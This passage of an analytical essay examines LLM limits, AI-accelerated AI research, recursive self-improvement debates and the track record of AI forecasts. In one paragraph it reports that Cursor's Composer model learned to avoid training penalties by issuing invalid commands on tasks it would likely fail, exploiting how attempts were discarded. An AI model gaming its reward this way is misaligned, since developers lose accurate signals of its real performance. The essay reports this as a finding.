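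Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Since people learn these quickly too, he concludes that they may have "better machine learning, period". People could also be reusing older abilities, such as language and a sense of space. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that evolution favoured efficient learning itself, which would explain where the better method came from, though it would still be an advantage.

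Models could match people at many jobs without closing this gap. A developer can train a model on far more examples than any person will see and then run a million copies of it, so a model that learns very slowly still only has to learn bookkeeping once. But this doesn't help a model learn the habits of one particular company, because no data about them exists elsewhere. Javed makes a similar point about wanting to teach a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other users.

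### What models learned after release in 2026

Models became much more reliable at using long contexts in 2026. In one test, eight nearly identical requests are hidden in a conversation of up to a million tokens, and the model must repeat its answer to a particular one. Anthropic reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier.

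Finding a passage is easier than learning from it. Early in 2026, Shihan Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University tested how well models learn from a text with CL-bench, for which experts wrote 500 sets of unfamiliar material, such as the rules of an invented legal system or the manual for a new product. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of the tasks that depended on this material. To solve a task, a model had to meet every requirement, and there were about 17 per task on average. If its errors were independent, GPT-5.1 met roughly 92% of the individual requirements. A new bookkeeper with that success rate would still make frequent mistakes, though GPT-5.1 is now more than a year old.

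Other researchers are designing models that update their weights as they read. At the end of December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues published a design that trains part of the network on the text it is reading, so the model can retain information from a document without storing every token. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a standard transformer and predicted text about as well. It was much worse than the transformer at finding an exact detail in a long text, which bookkeepers routinely need to do.

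In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT tried something close to Karpathy's idea of sleep. They gave a model an example of how to do a task, then trained it to respond the same way without the example. The model learned several skills in sequence and forgot little of the earlier ones, while ordinary training on the same examples caused much more forgetting. The method worked better with larger models, because they learn more from an example in context. This is encouraging for people who expect scaling to help, but the tasks were short and came with good examples, which many jobs lack.

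The best evidence from a product comes from Cursor, which makes software for programmers. In March 2026, Cursor reported that it could release a retrained version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, based on how customers had responded to the last one. In a comparison, customers kept 2.3% more of the new version's edits and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded attempts that contained them. This worked until Cursor began counting those attempts as failures.

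Those updates pool feedback from many customers, so they improve Composer for programmers in general but don't teach it the habits of one office. xAI has also promised weekly improvements to its Grok 4.2 model, though *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, found no published scores when the test version came out. Neither company has reported the trial that would answer Patel, in which a model works for one employer for six months and a newly installed copy then attempts the same tasks.

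## Whether AI research done by models could fill the gaps

Patel still can't get a model to edit his videos, yet he expects AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030. He explains why in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the fullest statement of an indirect argument for sufficiency:

1. LLMs become very good at work whose results software can check, as they have in mathematics.
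2. Much AI research is work of this kind. A researcher changes a training method, trains a model and measures whether it has improved.
3. LLMs should therefore soon match the best human AI researchers, and companies can run huge numbers of them.
4. The methods they find will improve models in general, including at work that software can't check.
5. LLMs could therefore lead to machines with every human skill, even if LLMs in their present form would stall.

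Patel thinks step 3 is at most a couple of years away. He expects it to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting machine might not be an LLM, so LLMs would be sufficient only in the least direct sense.

### The comparison with mathematics

Patel accepts Ord's point that models have shown little sign of asking deep new questions, but replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new concept such as topology more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want methods that work, and deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory. Trying thousands of ideas and keeping the few that help would be far more valuable to these companies than to mathematicians.

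His example is the transformer, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks it could have been invented two years earlier, because several people had already noticed the advantages of attention, a way for a network to pass information between distant parts of a sequence. On this view, a system that kept combining known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

The right combination is much easier to pick out afterwards. A more serious difference from mathematics is that AI ideas are harder to test. OpenAI's October results took about three hours of ordinary computing each, and a valid proof stays valid. Testing a training method requires training a model, the result varies from run to run, and a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. A system that tried AI ideas one after another would need more computing for each attempt and learn less from it.

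### Measurements inside the companies

The most thorough evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its public case on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

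The index measures how fast models improve but not why. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when, on nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic got a one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't judge METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

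Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was more cautious than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company published a document saying AI had sped up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026, had Claude investigate how people and models carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the AI's role on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.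 Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

The 26% figure calls for caution, partly because Claude was judging its own contribution. It also doesn't measure how much faster research went. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. But the true gain could be much larger if Claude also helped with the remaining tasks.

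OpenAI's best-known figures measure how much its researchers use AI agents. Over the summer, the heaviest tenth of users among its researchers went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. Emberson describes similar growth among its researchers in general in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI also ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts the time agents run, whether or not they discover anything.

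OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) accepts that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers, and that people still choose what to study and which results to pursue. But the company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) looked at the whole process and found no significant acceleration, though AI had automated some parts of the work. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. His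 remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but both statements could be true if the help began to matter only recently, or if it contributed to new models without raising the overall pace.

The difference between the companies may also be real. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google had not made coding agents a priority while it was defending its search business from ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). If so, DeepMind had less to gain from its own tools, and its result is weak evidence of what is possible elsewhere.

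### Why a doubling takes so much extra work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by far more than two, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose that each once contributed one unit a year, for a total of two. To reach four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding those methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

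speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling the speed without extra chips takes nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the requirement higher still. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside.

She calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, but such reports are poor confirmation. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

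Cotra expects better models to speed researchers up further, so the gains could compound quickly. But in her estimate, ten times the work produced only twice the progress, which suggests that much of the extra labour is wasted when computing power doesn't grow with it.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the feedback loop

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, discusses this kind of compounding with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI finds ways to use them more efficiently. That produces still better AI, until a decade of progress takes perhaps six months.

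Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. He accepts that a feedback loop could happen, but doubts it would run through many successive tenfold improvements before fizzling out. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. He argues that companies are close to automating the whole research process and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, though he is somewhat uncertain about the acceleration. In his view, current weaknesses such as poor data efficiency would then "melt away relatively quickly".

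Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. The debate is over whether this extra labour would outweigh the greater difficulty of finding new ideas. The next doubling takes less than 12 months only if it does.

| Doubling | Each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | Each needs 3 times the work | 1.5 times the work, with experiments as important as labour |
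|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 | 18 | 12.7 |
| Third | 6.8 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 40.5 | 14.3 |

Progress explodes in the first case and dies away in the second. The last column uses Cotra's formula with a fixed amount of experimenting, so doubling the labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast, which is enough to turn the explosion into a slow decline. Kokotajlo could fairly reply that more efficient methods also reduce the resources each experiment needs, which would move the third case back towards the first. How far it moves depends on how many ideas researchers can test on small models and how many they can test only in a full-sized training run that takes months.

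METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours Kokotajlo somewhat, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop). Another year of acceleration would also fall well short of the long run of improvements that Erdil doubts.

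### Whether software can recognise good research

Cindy Wu objected that Patel's essay leaves out the hardest part, which is defining a score that captures what people want and that a model can't cheat. Someone has to do this before a model can improve the score, and she thinks it is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replied that good measures already exist. He named pretraining loss, the number of open mathematical problems a model solves, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

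The record of two of these measures supports Wu. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what reasoning training adds, so an automated researcher that pursued only lower loss would have discarded reasoning models, the most important discovery of 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered unfamiliar games, the other measure, but couldn't make a single sale for Andon Labs. A model can evidently do very well on Patel's measures and still lack the skills they are supposed to represent.

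Patel's better reply is that methods spread beyond the problems they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same training helped in many other fields. He adds that machine learning specialists with no expertise in other subjects have made most of the improvement in pretraining data, through better filtering and synthetic text.

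This makes step 4 believable, but the spread has been uneven. After two years of reasoning models, METR still found judgment lagging behind coding. Research taste, the ability to tell which project should get the next thousand chips, is a form of judgment, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was right. Automated researchers could partly make up for poor taste by trying more ideas, but only if they had the computing power to test them, so poor taste and limited computing power make each other worse.

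### The skills this route would reach last

Learning on the job could be among the first gaps to close. Inventing a better learning method doesn't require new sensors or decades of data, and a researcher can test one by giving a model a month of unfamiliar work and comparing it with a copy that hasn't done the work. The gap in visual perception should also close fairly early, since pictures and videos are plentiful and software can check many answers about them.

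Writing and business strategy would probably take longer. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person might become a good strategist from a few dozen cases, as executives do, or learn an editor's taste from a few months of corrections. But faster research can't make the results of a five-year plan arrive sooner, so people might have such a strategist for years before they could be sure it was good.

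Physical skill depends on data that thinking alone can't supply, but better learning methods would shrink the robot data gap, perhaps dramatically. If robots learned as much from an hour of practice as people do, a thousand of them working around the clock would gather 24,000 hours of practice a day, or about twelve years of full-time work. Simple chores may not require better learning methods. Erdil, who has doubts about the feedback loop, still expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed within a year.

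That leaves work that depends on fine touch, such as plumbing and surgery. Models doing research could help design a better fingertip or a more realistic simulator, but someone would still have to manufacture the fingertip, fit it to many robots and use it until it wore out. Each new version would take weeks or months however quickly the models worked, so these would probably be the last skills AI matched.

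## How forecasts of the order and speed of progress have fared

The expectation that AI will match plumbers and surgeons last is a forecast about the order of progress. AI researchers have made dated forecasts of this kind since 2016, and some can now be checked.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The surveys received 352, 738 and 2,778 replies, with response rates between 15% and 21%.

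*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) set out the method, which changed little between surveys. Each person considered a few randomly chosen tasks. Half the people named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chances for fixed years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. If one person gives a task a 90% chance by 2030 and two others give it 30%, the average is 50%, so the forecast is 2030 even though two of the three think the task will probably take longer.

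*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, should it choose to. The definition did not require anyone to sell or use the result.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not yet |
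| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | Done by 2023 |
| Do a truck driver's whole job | 2027 | – | About 2035 | Not yet |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 | 2032 | About 2030 | No clear case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2050 | 2027 | By 2033 | Done in 2025 |
| Do a surgeon's whole job | 2053 | – | After 2050 | Not yet |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Proofs in 2026, choice of theorems still in doubt |
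| Wire a new house | – | – | 2040 | Not yet |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | – | – | 2050 | Done in 2026 |

The 2022 dates come from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which summarises the answers slightly differently. This can shift a date by several years, as with theorems, where his date from the 2016 survey is 2066 instead of 2059. The Putnam is a very hard annual contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human entrant scored 90.

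The 352 specialists surveyed in 2016 expected machines to fold laundry 37 years before proving publishable theorems, but the theorems came first, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Seven tasks in the table have a 2016 forecast. The order is now known for 15 of the possible pairs, and the survey got seven of those right, about as many as guessing would. If the theorem task counts as unfinished, because models have not shown that they can choose good theorems, the survey got seven of 11 right. The respondents ordered the purely mental tasks well but badly misjudged how those compared with physical ones.

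Seven tasks are a small sample, and some are famous for being surprising. Levermore (2023), in a review for AI Impacts, thought the full list was slight evidence that the experts could generally tell which areas would advance fastest, but found that text and programming had progressed faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

### Why the later surveys did worse

Alexander at first found the 2016 forecasts astonishingly good. Of the 12 that he could score in 2023, six had come true earlier than expected and six were late. The 2022 survey did much worse. Its respondents expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed, had passed them. The respondents also predicted that it would take until 2027 for a program to play poker well enough to win the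 World Series, but the judges ruled that one had reached that standard in 2019.

Across all the tasks, the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to succeed correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that arrived later. However, he made that count within about a year of the survey, before any of the forecast dates had passed, so no milestone could yet have been late.

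His explanation is that people with no real model of the future give an answer that sounds reasonable. They might call a hard but possible task "six years away" in 2016 and again in 2022. The median forecast slipped by three years between the two surveys, halfway between the six years expected if forecasters did only this and the zero expected if they had stuck to their dates. In the published version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later.

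By contrast, the forecast for when AI would write a bestselling novel moved earlier, from 2049 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). By 2023 it was about 2030, according to AI Impacts. Researchers mostly revised their forecasts after they had seen better language models.

People do not hold firm views on the headline question of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The year given an even chance was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. But when the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the year moved to 2116. Asking people how likely the change was by a given year, instead of the year by which it would reach a given likelihood, doubled the expected wait from 17 years to 34. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a 2012–13 survey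 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had a median of 2040, but it asked only when machines would do most professions as well as a typical person. These dates are too imprecise to support either side of the plateau debate.

Researchers also tended to put work like their own last. The 2023 survey asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last machines could take over. The largest group of answers, 91, named jobs in computing and mathematics. The sciences came second with 77, and management received 49. In 2016, European respondents expected machines to take 46 years to do a surgeon's job and 80 to do an AI researcher's. North American respondents expected 41 and 124 years. People know the difficulties of their own work in detail, which may make other people's work look easier than it is.

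### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Economists have tried to forecast the order of progress from the content of jobs. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford named three bottlenecks to automation: perceiving and handling objects in untidy places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With machine learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce these judgments from nine ratings of each job, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. Applying the model to 702 occupations, they estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

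The model gave dishwashers a 77% chance of automation, mathematicians about 5% and writers about 4%. Ten years later Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), asked which tasks an LLM could help someone finish in half the time. On their broadest measure, human raters judged that all of the tasks of mathematicians and writers qualified, and none of a dishwasher's did. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because saving a worker's time is different from replacing the worker, but dishwashers rank highest of the three jobs in the first and lowest in the second. Schaal's index of exposure to automation matches the later ranking.

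Handling objects, the first bottleneck to automation that Frey and Osborne identified, is still hard for machines. Their model wrongly treated dishwashing as routine, even though it involves handling wet plates. Creative intelligence turned out to be a much weaker barrier, at least for proofs and short texts. Social intelligence is harder to assess, since a chatbot can comfort or persuade someone in writing but cannot calm a frightened patient while changing a dressing.

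### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, asked more directly about scaling in its report *Future of AI Research* (2025). The question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. As van der Weij noted on a forum, 76% of the 475 respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 67% of all respondents were academics, 19% worked for companies and, according to The Decoder, 53% were in North America.

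The question behind the 76% figure covered every current approach and mentioned only scaling, though people often cite the result as a vote against LLMs. Someone who expected an LLM with one new method for memory to reach general intelligence by 2030 could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The question also set no date. The respondents answered before most of the gains from reasoning training, and many might answer differently now. Still, no system has yet matched people in everything, so nothing has proved the majority wrong.

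According to The Decoder, the panel behind the report listed specific weaknesses that included long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, and dealing with the real world. Less than two years later, models had mastered unfamiliar games that require many steps of planning. They had made far less progress on continual learning, and robots running such models still failed at much of the housework researchers gave them.

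### Things LLMs were never supposed to do

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text explains this. By 2023 ChatGPT answered such questions correctly. Its training data may have included discussions of LeCun's example, but models also handle new versions with different objects. The mistake does not refute his broader claim that LLMs understand the physical world much less well than people do.

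In 2020, Bender and Koller noted that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model could do such sums. GPT-3, released the same year and trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

ChatGPT got a D on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exams, and in January 2023 he bet that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later.

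In 2022, Gary Marcus offered a more careful bet of $100,000 that AI would pass no more than two of five tests by 2029. The tests were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form that software can check. AI seems likely to pass the last test, now that Claude has written out the Riemann proof for the proof checker Lean. No robot is close to passing the cooking test. If Marcus loses, it will probably be because AI passes at least three of the four tests that don't require a robot.

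Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics to have published a list of dated predictions. On 1 January 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks objects that remote staff still help the cars, but most people would say that he was eight years too pessimistic. His prediction that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030 still looks sound.

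### Things that were supposed to have happened by now

Optimists have most often been wrong about physical work and about how quickly employers would replace people. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's driverless car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The boy became old enough to get one four and a half years later, before Waymo, the project's successor, had opened its driverless service to the general public anywhere. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. In January 2025 he expected several thousand of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots to be doing useful work by the end of the year, but a year later he told investors that the company's factories were not using them in any material way.

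Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would clearly do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, programs match specialists at spotting some diseases on scans, but hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. Hinton treated reading scans, a part of the job where answers can be checked, as the whole job, but radiologists also choose tests, talk to other doctors and deal with rare cases.

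Forecasts about agents have been wrong by less. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service staff. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was wrong for the software industry as a whole, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A forecast that comes true a year or two late can mislead someone planning a career, but it isn't evidence of a plateau.

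### Recent scores and the tests of 2027

In the most recent review of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. He had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September.

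LLMs have done especially well at mathematics and at generating revenue. People who expected fast progress would have looked less accurate if their forecasts had been judged on household chores and whole occupations.

Progress in mathematics also changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Early in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. He describes models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, barely managed school contest problems in 2024, won a gold medal in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. That progress is real, but his new date depends on AI research being like mathematics, so his change of mind is not separate evidence that other skills will follow.

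In the debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil made predictions for 2027 that will be fairly easy to score. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots will do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

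The laundry forecast is demanding. Figure's robot took about five times as long to handle its towels as an adult would, so robots would have to speed up that much in a year while also failing less often. The forecast about "any" Steam game is demanding too, because Steam sells tens of thousands of games, many of which need quick reactions. If both forecasts come true, AI will have overcome two supposed weaknesses on the schedule of a relatively cautious forecaster. If Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 fails, his argument could still be right about 2029.

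### How much the failed predictions prove

A claim that LLMs will never do something can be proved wrong but never conclusively proved right. If critics name 20 such limits and models pass 12 of them, the record will show 12 failures and no successes, even if the other eight limits are permanent. This weakens optimists' common argument that critics have been wrong about LLMs so many times that nobody should believe the next limit they propose.

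Those 12 failures should still change one's mind to some extent. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance of one permanent limit, equally likely to be any of the 20, and a 50% chance of none. If there is a limit, the chance that it is not among the 12 skills already mastered is 8/20, or 0.4. If there is none, models were bound to pass all 12 sooner or later. The chance that a limit exists is now

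(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29.

The failures have cut the probability sharply, from 50% to 29%, but it is still far from zero. The chance that any particular one of the remaining eight is the limit has risen slightly, from 2.5% to 3.6%.

Several of the eight remaining skills, such as delicate handwork, are ones that critics had the strongest reasons to doubt machines could learn, including a lack of recordings and slow practice. A critic who points to one of these skills and explains what is missing deserves more attention than one who just finds it hard to imagine a machine doing it. The critics' worst mistakes mostly came from failing to imagine what a model could learn from text.

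Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years was badly wrong, and many people have since repeated it with later dates. These failures are a good reason to distrust the next date, especially for robots, but a weaker reason to think that machines will never do all human work, because they did eventually win at chess, recognise a cup and drive passengers around San Francisco.
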